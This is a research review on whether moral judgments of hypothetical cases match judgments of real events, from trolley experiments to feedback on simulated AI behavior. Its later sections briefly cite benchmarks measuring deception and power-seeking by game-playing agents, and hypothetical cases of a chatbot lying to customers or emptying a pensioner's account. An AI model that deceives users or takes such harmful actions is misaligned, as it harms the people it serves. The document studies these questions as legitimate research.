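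Skeptics also object that philosophers invented these examples and that the puzzle disappears in proper stories. *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance* (Liao, Strohminger and Sripada, 2014) tested this with stories in recognizable genres. In one, written like a Greek myth, Hippolytos tricks Larisa into eating a leaf that binds her to him forever, and Zeus declares that he acted justly. Students were less willing to accept that the trick was right in the world of the story if they personally disagreed with Zeus (agreement and acceptance correlated at 0.50), but more willing if they knew Greek myths better (0.52).

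The first correlation suggests that readers apply their own morals to stories, and the second suggests that genre can weaken this tendency. Both correlations could have other causes. For example, someone who enjoys myths may be better at imagining all sorts of things.

The researchers then varied the genre themselves. Thirty people each read two short stories in which a religious leader announces that the youngest girl must die to bring back the light, and her mother gives her up. One was a police procedural set in Texas in 2010, with a preacher and a mother named Mary. The other was an Aztec creation myth, with a high priest and a mother named Ixchel. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the mother did the right thing in the world of the story. The ratings averaged 3.03 for Mary and 4.17 for Ixchel. Participants were about equally sure that each mother believed she was right (5.60 and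 5.93), so they weren't confusing the mother's opinion with the facts of the story.

Liao and colleagues say participants tended to accept that Ixchel did the right thing. This somewhat overstates the result, since the average rating of 4.17 is barely above the midpoint and the answers varied widely. The stories also differ in time, place and names, so the experiment changed more than a label. The researchers reasonably reply that the setting is part of what makes a genre.

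The researchers think that readers of a myth accept that a god's command can make an act right. If so, those readers apply a different standard inside the story, which would be the clearest case of a changed standard in any of these experiments. A simpler explanation would be that readers assume different facts in each story. In a creation myth the gods exist and the sun may really need renewing, so a mother who gives up her daughter could be saving everyone else, whereas in a police procedural she has given a baby to a deluded preacher and the sacrifice would save no one. A reader could therefore rate Ixchel higher than Mary while applying the same ordinary views about killing one person to save many. The researchers asked what each mother believed about her own conduct, but not whether readers thought the sacrifice would bring back the sun.

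## Do judgments about hypothetical cases predict judgments and choices in real ones?

Nearly all the judgments discussed so far came from people who read about an act. Even the "real" acts in Sabo and Giner-Sorolla's experiments, such as Sam's punch, were events that participants only read about. They were judging hypothetical cases, which they imagined without believing that they were happening. If people judge described acts differently from acts that really take place, experiments that compare fiction with "reality" have used a doubtful baseline.

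### Judging, predicting and doing

Suppose someone finds a wallet in the street and keeps the cash. To compare hypothetical judgments with real ones, researchers could ask one group whether this would be wrong and ask another group, who had just watched it happen, whether it was wrong. To compare hypothetical judgments with real choices, they could ask people whether keeping the cash would be wrong, then leave a wallet in their path and see what they do. To compare hypothetical choices with real ones, they could ask people what they would do with the wallet and then run the same test.

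The most important comparison for learning people's standards is between their judgments of hypothetical cases and their judgments of real ones, because standards are what people judge by. A woman who says it is wrong to keep the cash in a wallet she found may keep it because she needs the money, and still think it wrong. If she predicted that she would hand the wallet in, she was wrong about herself, not about morality. Choices are still some evidence of standards, since we would begin to doubt her sincerity if she kept every wallet she found and never felt bad about it. But the best-known experiments measured choices, and people often cite them as if they had measured moral judgment.

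### Money against another person's pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend it to protect a stranger from electric shocks. In each of twenty rounds, paying £1 prevented the shock, paying less weakened it, and paying nothing delivered it at full strength. The researchers would multiply any money left by up to ten, so a participant could leave with up to £200. Participants met the stranger, felt a mild sample shock and watched the stranger's hand on video after each decision. The stranger was working with the researchers, who had recorded the videos earlier.

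Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. On average they said they would keep £1.53, whereas the people with real money kept £12.52. A separate group of 88 had predicted how others would behave, and 74% of them expected people to inflict less pain when the shocks were real.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers asked the question. The written version asked whether people would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money, while the real version allowed twenty separate decisions and partial payments. The average and spread of the written answers are what we would get if two of the 26 people had kept the full £20 and everyone else had kept nothing, so people apparently couldn't answer that they would pay to stop most of the shocks and keep the rest of the money.

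A second study supports this suspicion. FeldmanHall and colleagues wrote three more hypothetical versions, each richer than the last: a longer description, a computer task with all twenty rounds, and a version in which people also met the stranger and felt the sample shock. The amount people kept rose at every step, and in the richest version they kept about as much as in the real one. That group had only 15 people, so the study could have missed a difference of around £3. But even though the money and shocks were still imaginary, most of the original £11 gap had gone, so being hypothetical can't have been its main cause.

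The researchers suggest that people who read a bare description fall back on the rule against harming others because imaginary money tempts them very little. That plausibly explains their choices, but nobody in the experiment said whether keeping the money was wrong, so the people who kept £12 may have had the same moral standard as those who said they would keep nothing.

### Five mice and one

Much research on moral judgment uses the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man.

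Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested a version of the trolley problem with live mice. Students in Ghent first rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone for the greater good in ten written dilemmas. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. An experimenter explained that the five would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, whatever the student did. Another 83 students only imagined the situation and said whether they would press the button.

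In the real version, 84% of students pressed the button, compared with 66% who said they would in the imagined version. Students' answers to the ten written dilemmas predicted the imagined choice (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no relationship) but not the real one (odds ratio 1.35). However, students who had been more willing to sacrifice one for many in the dilemmas reported less doubt and discomfort about the real choice.

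Two features of the experiment make it hard to draw conclusions about standards. First, the students made moral judgments about the ten dilemmas, most of which involved killing people, but in the laboratory they made a choice about hurting mice. Someone can refuse to kill an innocent person to save five, yet have no such objection to hurting a mouse, without being inconsistent. Second, many students had some doubt that the shocks were real. Asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, they averaged 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 12 had been completely sure, most felt very uncomfortable, and accounting for their skepticism didn't change the results. But the average student seems to have thought the mice had a roughly even chance of being hurt.

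### What the critics found

Four research teams published replies. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that Bostyn and colleagues had found a significant link in one group but not in the other, and had not tested whether the two links differed. When Evans and Brandt ran that test, the difference was not significant. The study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so this result doesn't show that the links were equally strong.

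Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalyzed the same data. The students had rated both options in each dilemma (sacrificing one individual or letting the larger group suffer), so Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other to show which option each student preferred. The link between this score and the real choice fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.077). In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded the first criticism but rejected the subtraction, partly because it gives the same score to someone who likes both options and someone who dislikes both. They also maintained that even if there were a small true link, the dilemmas would have little power to predict behavior, which seems fair given the data from the mice.

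The other disagreement was about what hypothetical cases are for. Plunkett and Greene accept that trolley problems can measure differences between people, but argue that they are most useful for comparing cases, such as the lever and the footbridge, which can show what sways the same person's judgment. They think criticizing the dilemmas for failing to predict behavior is like criticizing a visual illusion for failing to measure eyesight. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) add that people rarely face such decisions but constantly judge others who do, and that hypothetical cases can show what people think the rules should be.

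This defense suits a question about moral standards, because a person's standard for other people's conduct need not match her own behavior. But it also depends on the assumption that people would judge a real event much as they judge a description of it. Colman, Gold and Pulford observed in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the experiment with the mice couldn't test this assumption, because Bostyn and colleagues had not asked anyone in either version whether pressing the button was morally right.

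Colman and colleagues also found the opposite in one experiment, where participants could stop five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal instead. The meals were real, and fewer people intervened than had said they would, among both British and Chinese participants.

| Choice | Imagined | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Money kept while a stranger gets shocks (of £20) | £1.53 | £12.52 |
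| Redirected a shock from five mice to one | 66% | 84% |
| Redirected the loss of a meal, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Redirected the loss of a meal, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets answer that the orphanage case differs from theirs in important ways. The children would not have had these meals without the experiment, so they benefited whatever participants chose, and they were on another continent. These differences may well explain the results. They also mean that no general rule, such as "people are more willing to sacrifice one for many when the choice is real", fits all the evidence.

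### Judging a decision as it happens

The most relevant experiment compares judgments about hypothetical cases with judgments about real ones. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) first gave 1,215 people a written case. In some versions, five contestants on a game show are about to lose their prize money, and a man named Peter can press a button so that one other contestant loses prize money instead. Peter is either a fellow contestant or a member of the audience.

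They then staged the same situation at the University of Leicester, with 202 people in groups of 35 to 40. Some played a quiz for prizes of £10 or more while the others watched. The quiz stopped when six players had won, and the researchers announced that five of them would lose their winnings unless someone pressed the button, in which case only the sixth would lose. Some participants decided whether to press it, and others judged what a player or an audience member in that position should do. The researchers picked one decision at random and carried it out, so participants were not deceived about the stakes.

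About 78% of the people who had the button pressed it. Of the observers who took a side, 57% said the person should press it. Yet when participants rated how right or wrong pressing it would be, the average rating in every group was slightly toward wrong. The act can therefore look widely accepted, barely accepted or mildly condemned, depending on which measure a researcher reports. People can apparently think something is a little wrong and still think someone should do it, perhaps because they weigh practical considerations as well as moral ones.

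Peter's role also mattered differently in the two versions. In the written game show, people were more inclined to say that he should press the button if he was in the audience. In the real quiz, more observers said that a player should press it (67%) than said that an audience member should (47%). Gold and colleagues treat this as a reversal, but neither result is secure. In the written version with £10 prizes, the closest match to the quiz, the effect of role just missed significance (*p* = 0.066). In the quiz, it was significant when the researchers compared the numbers of people for and against (*p* = 0.046) but not when they compared average ratings (*p* = 0.075). The observers in Leicester were also part of the event, and players may have pictured themselves losing £10.

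The same team measured both judgments and actions in Gold, Pulford and Colman (2015), *Do as I say, don't do as I do*, again using the orphans' meals. According to Colman and colleagues' summary, participants could save the five either by clicking a switch or by dragging a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat. Significantly more people judged it permissible to click the switch than to drag the photograph, as in written trolley problems. However, people's actions did not differ significantly between the two versions.

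People therefore reached the familiar verdict even when the stakes were real, at least for small losses to distant people, though their behavior didn't follow it closely. Still, people who rated an action as more right were more likely to take it. These results modestly support using hypothetical cases to learn about people's moral standards, and they give reason not to infer those standards from behavior alone.

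### When the victims are people in the room

Bostyn's team later repeated the experiment with human victims. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants in two studies decided whether to let two people receive painful electric shocks or have a third person receive one instead. The victims were working with the researchers, but the shocks were real.

In the experiment Bostyn describes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, participants answered written dilemmas two weeks before choosing whether to redirect the shock. To redirect it, they had to approach the third person, make eye contact and push a button attached to that person's shoulder. They then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again.

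This time, responses to the written dilemmas moderately predicted what people did, according to the latest version of the study, though Bostyn himself calls the connection "very modest" in his essay. The result is still more encouraging than the one with the mice, probably in part because the written dilemmas and the real choice were now both about people. The sample was also about four times as large, which makes a weak link easier to detect. Neither the participant's distance from the possible victims nor the victims' gender had a significant effect on choices.

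About a third of participants switched when they faced the choice a second time. Bostyn writes that the first decision did not predict the second, which is compatible with two thirds repeating their choice. If 80% redirected the shock each time and the two choices were unrelated, we would expect 32% to switch.

Most of those who switched wanted to spread the pain fairly, since some people had already suffered and others hadn't. Other participants gave reasons that written dilemmas seldom allow for. One thought that the two people sitting together at least had each other, while the single person was already unlucky to be alone. Another felt that fate had assigned the seats and did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim.

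People can change their verdict between the first and second rounds without changing their standard. Someone who cares about both total pain and fairness has only the total to consider in the first round, but in the second she can also consider what happened in the first. A single written dilemma that leaves out this history can't show how much weight she gives it, however vividly the case is described.

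Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found that answers to hypothetical dilemmas can help predict choices with real consequences years later. He recruited 301 people who had answered written trolley problems four or five years earlier. In 15 new scenarios, they chose whether to divert a trolley heading for bags of money, each standing for another participant's $1 bonus. One scenario, chosen at random, determined whose bonuses the researcher actually destroyed. The earlier answers significantly predicted the new choices. But cruel or manipulative personality traits, which were linked to hypothetical choices in the earlier study, did not show the same link with choices about bonuses. The stakes were also much lower than the deaths described in the original problems.

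These studies distinguish whether hypothetical and real averages match from whether the people who score high in one also score high in the other. If everyone's hypothetical answers were off by the same amount, the average would be wrong but the ranking of people would still be right. Hypothetical dilemmas predict real averages poorly and rankings somewhat better. The averages are what matter for measuring how strongly the public condemns an act.

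### Pushing a virtual man off a bridge

Virtual reality lets researchers stage scenes that no ethics board would allow in real life. *Alcohol, empathy, and morality* describes a set-up in which the participant wears a headset and stands on a footbridge behind a large person while a railcar heads for five people on the track. The participant decides in real time whether to use a joystick to push the large person. Beforehand, everyone practices by pushing a plain three-dimensional shape when a tone sounds.

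Patil and colleagues reported in 2014 that many people who rejected sacrificing one person to save others in written dilemmas chose to do it when they faced the same dilemmas as virtual scenes on a computer. Participants also showed more arousal in the virtual scenes. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) reported a larger gap in the footbridge dilemma. Of those who read the dilemma, 10% judged it acceptable to push the man, but 63% of those in virtual reality pushed him.

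Only 10% of the readers said they would push the man, the same share who said pushing him was acceptable. Changing the question from "is it acceptable?" to "would you do it?" made no difference, so something about the virtual scene, rather than a gap between judging and acting, explains the different result there.

According to *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of this research, a later experiment found the same discrepancy whether or not participants had drunk alcohol. But the discrepancy doesn't appear in every dilemma. Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, cite an early experiment in which 90% of participants diverted a virtual trolley with a switch, much as people say they would in written dilemmas.

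Carron and colleagues mention that people may treat the virtual scene as a game, in which the sacrifice seems trivial. The set-up encourages this, because the joystick that pushes things and the practice round of pushing suggest to participants what the designers expect.

Another explanation is that a virtual scene makes the push look more likely to work. Readers of the footbridge dilemma may doubt that one man's body would stop a trolley. In an experiment with a medical dilemma, Carron and colleagues found that people were more willing to choose the sacrifice when the action was plausible, while setting the dilemma in the Covid-19 pandemic made no difference. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* reports that people are less willing to break a moral rule when the options or their consequences seem implausible. A virtual scene might remove some of that doubt, so people could approve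 of the push more because they think it will save five people, without applying a different moral standard.

Virtual reality can add some things that a written case lacks, such as time pressure, the sight of the people at risk and the need to carry out the action oneself. But someone who pushes a virtual man knows that nobody will die, so her act is closer to a player's act in a video game than to a killing. Readers who call the push unacceptable are judging a case in which a man dies. The two groups can therefore respond differently while sharing one moral standard. To learn whether the standard differs, researchers would have to ask the people in headsets to judge a real push as well as their own virtual one.

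### What people say they would pay

Economists have studied a related problem for decades. Governments sometimes want to know how much people value a clean river or a protected forest, and since nobody sells these things, they ask people what they would pay. People usually say they would pay more than they actually pay when asked for the money. Economists call this hypothetical bias and often express it as a ratio, so a person who says £15 and pays £10 has a ratio of 1.5.

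In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 experimental studies and found that, when choices were hypothetical, people overstated how much they valued things by a factor of about three on average. James Murphy and colleagues analyzed 28 studies in 2005 and found that the typical overstatement was much smaller, with a median ratio of hypothetical to real value of 1.35. Their mean was about 2.6 because a few studies with very large ratios pulled it up.

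Economists have tried several ways to correct hypothetical bias. The simplest is a reminder known as "cheap talk". Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor (1999) told people about this bias before a hypothetical vote on donating to a public cause and asked them to vote as if the money were real. The results resembled those of real votes. But List tried a similar script in sports card auctions in 2001, and it worked on ordinary collectors but not on experienced dealers.

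Another correction is to ask people how certain they are. Patricia Champ and colleagues (1997) asked whether people would donate to an environmental project, then had those who said yes rate their certainty from 1 to 10. Counting only the people who answered 10 made hypothetical donations consistent with actual ones. Karen Blumenschein and colleagues (2008) compared this correction with cheap talk in a field experiment on a diabetes program, and only the certainty question removed the bias. A weakness of this method is that researchers usually choose the certainty cutoff by checking which one matches the real payments.

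The remaining approach is to let people's answers affect the outcome. Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argue that people have a reason to answer a survey truthfully only if they care about the outcome and think their answer might affect it. The question must also give them nothing to gain by lying, as with a single yes-or-no vote. In an experiment with List, published in 2014, they varied the chance that a vote on a public good would be binding. People voted much the same way whenever the vote had some chance of being binding, but differently when it had no chance.

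### Could the same corrections work for moral ratings?

All these corrections depend on a benchmark. Economists can compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay, but researchers who ask how wrong a punch is have no equivalent measure. They can't use behavior as the benchmark, because people do things they consider wrong. The nearest benchmark is how wrong similar people judge a real punch to be when they witness one.

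Reminders about hypothetical bias look least promising. They work, when they do, because people nearly always err in the same direction and can adjust. In the experiments on moral choice, people were more willing to hurt the stranger and the single mouse than hypothetical answers suggested, but less willing to take a meal from one orphan. A researcher would therefore not know which way to tell participants to adjust, and might only teach them what answer she wanted.

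Certainty scales would be easy to add, but researchers couldn't use them as they do for purchases. Treating an unsure "yes" as a "no" makes sense there because people who hesitate often don't buy, but an unsure "this is wrong" doesn't mean "this is fine". Researchers could instead check whether confident judgments are less likely to change when people see the real event. The mouse experiment gives a small reason for optimism, since people's answers to the written dilemmas predicted how much doubt they felt, though not what they chose.

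Giving answers real consequences is the most powerful correction, but the hardest to carry over from choices to judgments. Gold and colleagues, and Dickinson, did it for choices by picking one decision at random and carrying it out. For judgments, observers' ratings in the Leicester quiz could have decided whether the person who pressed the button lost part of her pay. But this would give observers a reason to misreport. An observer who thought the act wrong but the fine too harsh might give a milder rating than she believed, so her rating would mix her moral verdict with her views on punishment. It would be safer to tell raters that their verdicts will help set a rule for later rounds, and to ask separately what penalty, if any, should follow.

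Researchers can make a hypothetical case more detailed without adding real stakes. In FeldmanHall's experiment, a longer description closed only part of the gap between hypothetical and real choices, but most of the gap was gone once people also worked through all twenty rounds, met the stranger and felt a sample shock. For moral ratings, a fuller description would tell people who gets hurt, how badly, what else the person could have done and what happened before. Researchers would also need to ask people what they took the facts to be, since readers fill in whatever a story leaves out. Better descriptions could remove some of the differences that have nothing to do with moral standards, though they wouldn't prove that hypothetical verdicts match real ones. Researchers could then show one group a real event, give another group the full description, and ask both the same question on the same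 scale. The two game-show experiments came close to this, but they used different scales and very different groups of people.

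## Does feedback on simulated AI behavior show what people want from real AI actions?

A company could study how much people mind a chatbot lying to customers by asking them about a lie in a story, a written scenario or a test. This is cheaper and kinder than letting the chatbot lie to real customers and then asking them about it, but it relies on transfer, the degree to which judgments of simulated cases hold for real ones. Researchers have tested something like transfer for human conduct, using staged quizzes and electric shocks. There is less evidence about AI conduct, and much of it is hard to interpret because raters in different settings answer different questions.

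### What raters judge

Even ordinary preference feedback is only loosely connected to moral judgment, because someone can enjoy a flattering answer and still think flattery is wrong. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants rated which of two responses they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

People who rate role-play have even less reason to make moral judgments. For *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025), three annotators with at least a master's degree in language processing compared replies on seven qualities specific to role-play, given the character's profile and the conversation so far. A rater who wants a reply to suit the character should prefer a villain who lies convincingly to one who suddenly turns honest. Some role-play feedback comes from language models rather than people. For *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025),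 models played both the user and the character, six models wrote alternative replies, and another model scored them.

Written scenarios usually come with a moral question, but the question isn't always about what an AI system did. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans how acceptable they found practices such as letting AI determine criminal sentences. The respondents were judging the people who would hand over the decision. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, showed 28 interviewees seven invented ChatGPT conversations and asked whether the AI's own behavior was good or bad, moral or immoral. In one, ChatGPT tells a user who needs a confidence boost that people may find them exhausting.

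In text games and test environments, raters often work from instructions on what to count as good or bad. Their labels can be very useful to developers but may mostly show how well the raters followed those instructions.

### Feedback on accidents that never happened

An agent that learns by trial and error has to do something unsafe, such as driving off a cliff, to learn that it shouldn't. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for avoiding this, called ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. The method first uses recorded behavior to train a model of the environment, which predicts what will happen after each action. It then generates imagined sequences of behavior, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. The agent doesn't act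 in the environment itself until then.

ReQueST doesn't choose the imagined sequences at random. It looks for ones that the reward model is unsure about, scores very highly, scores very poorly or has seen nothing like before. It picks each sequence to maximize

informativeness + λ × log(probability of the sequence)

where λ sets how much realism counts. With λ at zero, the sequences can become incomprehensible to the person labelling them. If λ is very high, they are realistic but teach the reward model little.

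The researchers use a trolley problem to show why odd cases are useful. Someone who wants to minimize deaths and someone who refuses to divert harm onto others will give the same labels if one track is always empty or the trolley is already heading for the smaller group. They disagree only when the trolley is heading for the larger group and the other track also has people on it. Such cases are rare, so a developer who waited for one might never learn which view the rater held.

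ReQueST worked well in simple environments. In a navigation task, its agent never entered an unsafe area, while agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. But the "users" were computer programs with a fixed rule that gave an imagined accident the same label as a real one, so the experiment could not test whether people would do the same.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the programs with human contractors. The agent had to collect apples without falling off a cliff or touching certain red blocks. Contractors watched clips generated by a model of the environment and drew a curve showing how much reward the agent deserved at each moment. In the cliff task, training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than conventional training. Nearly all of those falls were mistakes by the contractors, who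 had explored the arena to supply data for that model. The trained agent made very few such mistakes.

This shows that people can give usable feedback on events that never happened. It is weak evidence of their values, because the researchers told the contractors to draw the curve higher as the agent approached an apple and below zero near a cliff edge or a block. One contractor supplied the feedback in each of the two rounds. The "real" environment was also virtual, so the researchers didn't compare judgments of an imagined fall with judgments of a fall that caused damage.

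### Moral labels for text games

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues had students label what players can do in 25 text adventures, mostly from the 1980s, for *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021). The students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code. They marked each morally significant event as good or bad, recorded whether it affected the player's character or others, and rated its severity from 1 to 3. Killing a person scores 3, theft scores 2, and lying and crude language score 1. If a player tries to do something bad and fails, the score drops by one point, though never below 1.

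Under the rulebook, annotators judged acts from what Cecchinato would call the internal perspective. They accepted whatever consequences the game described and applied everyday moral categories to them, so a murder in the game counted as a murder. They also labelled an act as bad if anything about it was bad, even if something else outweighed it. Killing an attacker to save a child might therefore get a 3 for the killing and a positive 3 for the life saved. These labels don't judge the act as a whole or the real person playing the game.

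Two annotators who independently labelled 42 scenarios agreed on the broad category every time and on the severity 95% of the time. This shows the rulebook is clear, but they might have agreed just as often if it had given lying a severity of 3. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) reports that trained crowd workers who were shown excerpts of play considered 81% of the labelled situations morally significant. In about a fifth of cases, they saw no moral issue where the students had seen one.

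Hendrycks and colleagues created their labels for testing agents and strongly discourage using them in deployed systems. By the rulebook's standards, 17.2% of the actions that earn points in expert playthroughs are immoral. A 2023 successor, MACHIAVELLI, covered 134 choose-your-own-adventure games and measured deception, harm and the pursuit of power. A language model did most of the labelling, and its labels were compared with human ones. Such labels can show how often an agent breaks a written moral code in a story, but not whether the public would want the same code applied to the agent's real actions.

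### The Moral Machine

In 2016, MIT researchers launched a website called the Moral Machine to ask people directly what they wanted from an AI system. Visitors chose who should die when a self-driving car's brakes failed, for instance two elderly pedestrians or a child in the car. The site collected about 40 million decisions from around the world.

Critics doubt that these choices show what people want from real cars. Banks and Koban (2021), in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, cite the objection that the survey presents driving as a choice between two evils, when the more realistic problems concern perception, classification and privacy. A real car is more likely to misidentify a pedestrian than to know her age. The survey also forced visitors to choose between lives. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say that the car should treat everyone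 equally, most did. So a visitor who spared the child may not have wanted cars to consider age at all.

Researchers have nevertheless used the survey's data to develop and test models of moral reasoning, and have applied the same method of paired choices to decisions such as who should get a kidney. Those later studies also tested whether people give the same answer when they see the same choice again, which the Moral Machine did not test.

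### Do people give the same answer twice?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between two imaginary kidney patients who differed in features such as how long they would live after a transplant. Participants completed up to ten sessions in two weeks and saw some pairs repeatedly. The researchers ran one study with 30 people and another with 82.

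When one patient had a clear advantage, people in the larger study picked the patient they usually chose at least 99% of the time. When the choice was controversial, people chose differently from usual in about 10% to 18% of cases across the two studies.

These percentages understate how often a person's answers to the same case conflict, because either answer could be the unusual one. In the larger study, people chose their usual patient about 86% of the time in hard cases. Allowing for differences between people, roughly one in five pairs of their answers would disagree. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were less consistent. When ten of the raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response only 68% of the time.

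Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Over the sessions, some came to rely on fewer patient features, perhaps because they had decided what mattered to them or because they were tired. Others changed in no clear pattern. A developer might want to follow a considered change of mind and ignore one caused by tiredness, but can't distinguish them using the choices alone.

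Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many ratings don't express a settled preference. Raters may have no opinion and answer because they were asked, or they may form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In the researchers' analysis of two datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would probably also flip some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain all of these reversals.

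One recommendation is to check whether a rater gives the same answer to equivalent questions in different words. This works when the facts stay the same, as with "90% survival" and "10% mortality", but it would be a bad test for comparing role-play with real events, because the facts differ. A rater who condemns a lie to a customer but accepts the same lie from a pirate in a story may have noticed that only the customer was deceived. A developer who discarded her answers as inconsistent would lose the information that shows why the two cases differ.

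A rater can also be consistent without answering the intended question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Similarly, a rater could judge every role-play by its writing quality and give the same answers a month later, but those answers wouldn't show how the rater thinks an AI system should behave.

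### The missing comparison

No study appears to have presented the same AI action to people as role-play, as a test and as a real event while keeping everything else the same. Several studies come close, but each omits part of this comparison.

Banks told her interviewees that the ChatGPT conversations weren't real and asked them to treat the conversations as real as far as they could. This is a sensible way to get people to take a scenario seriously. But everyone received the same instruction, so we can't tell from the interviews whether it worked or whether people would have judged more harshly if the conversations had been real.

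Banks and Koban varied what people heard about a robot, but not whether its actions were real. In an online experiment, 410 people watched a robot named Ray explain the rule she lived by, such as helping others or being logical. They then rated her conduct in seven morally ambiguous stories, including one where she cheats at trivia because a competitor is cheating. Ray's rule had no significant overall effect on how good or bad people thought her behavior was. This suggests that a sentence of explanation may not change people's verdicts much, but learning that a victim is real gives people more to consider than learning a robot's rule.

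Yang (2026), in *When AI Deceives*, studied deception in a game people played for fun, using 160,835 reviews of the role-playing game Baldur's Gate 3 posted after its various updates. "AI" here means scripted betrayals by game characters and disguised randomness, not chatbots. Where more reviews suggested that players had noticed deception, fewer players recommended the game, with a drop of about 0.4 percentage points across the observed range from an average of nearly 96%. The effect appeared among new players but not experienced ones.

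Players who disliked the deception may have objected to a character's lying, but they may also have thought the designers had cheated them or found the new version less fun. A recommendation also covers the whole game, so a player who hated one betrayal might still recommend it. The experienced players may have learned to expect tricks, as Diplomacy players expect broken promises, whereas a person who relies on an AI system to book a flight hasn't agreed to be tricked.

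### A character's words and the model's own

AI companies can't wait for the results of this experiment, so they have already written rules about fiction. One example is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for how models should behave. Some of its instructions are "guidelines" that the context can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI adds that customization should never override principles above the guideline level.

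Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document called *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The company generally prefers to cultivate good judgment in Claude and keeps strict rules for a limited set of cases. It calls words spoken in a role "performative assertions". In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi lists these, along with bluffing in Diplomacy, as exceptions to a personal rule against lying. But Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI persona, according to an Anthropic rule quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

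Under Anthropic's rule, the same sentence can be acceptable within a story and dishonest outside it. Suppose a user writes a scene in which a ship's doctor insists that he is human, and asks Claude to play the doctor. "I'm as human as you are" is then a line of dialogue. Claude would be lying if it repeated those words after the user stopped the story because she had begun to wonder who she was talking to.

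OpenAI's example is about tone and Anthropic's is about deception, but both fit the view that the standard stays the same while the thing being judged changes. Swearing is rude to someone who didn't ask for it, but not to someone who asked for a pirate's oaths. When someone asks a sincere question, the answer is an act toward a real person, so it can deceive them.

These rules are policies, not evidence of what the public wants, but they do show what a rater would need to know. In the doctor's case, a rater would have to work out whether the user was still playing, which might not be clear from a short excerpt. A rater who marks down "I'm as human as you are" without knowing this could be mistaking part of the game for a lie.

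### Reasons for and against expecting transfer

Simulated feedback lets developers learn how people judge a harmful action before anyone is hurt. They should not have to let an AI system empty a pensioner's bank account to find out how strongly people would object. It is also most plausible that simulated feedback matches judgments of real actions in cases like this one. People's answers are very stable when the choice is clear, and calling a story fictional barely changed how harshly people judged a murderer in it. If raters judge the theft as an event inside the scenario, they will probably condemn it much as they would a real theft.

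Developers also often need to know only which of two replies people prefer, not exactly how strongly they condemn each one. If every act seems two points less wrong in a story, people will still rank the acts in the same order. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas about human conduct were better at predicting which people would be more willing to act than at predicting average behavior. This gives some hope that relative judgments carry over to real situations even when absolute ones don't. But that evidence is about ranking people, and the ranking of acts could still differ between stories and real life.

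People probably excuse some simulated AI acts more than others. Fiction softens people's judgments of harm to others more than their judgments of impurity, and people judge fictional acts more harshly when they control them. Both findings concern human players, but similar considerations seem to matter for AI. Eriksson and colleagues found that five qualities predicted very accurately how acceptable people found different uses of AI: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. A simulation removes most of the risk, since no real bank account is emptied, for example. It leaves much of the unnaturalness, since a chatbot that declares its love to a widower may seem as creepy in a simulation as in real life. If people weigh these qualities the same way in both settings, simulation should increase the acceptability of risky acts more than that of creepy ones.

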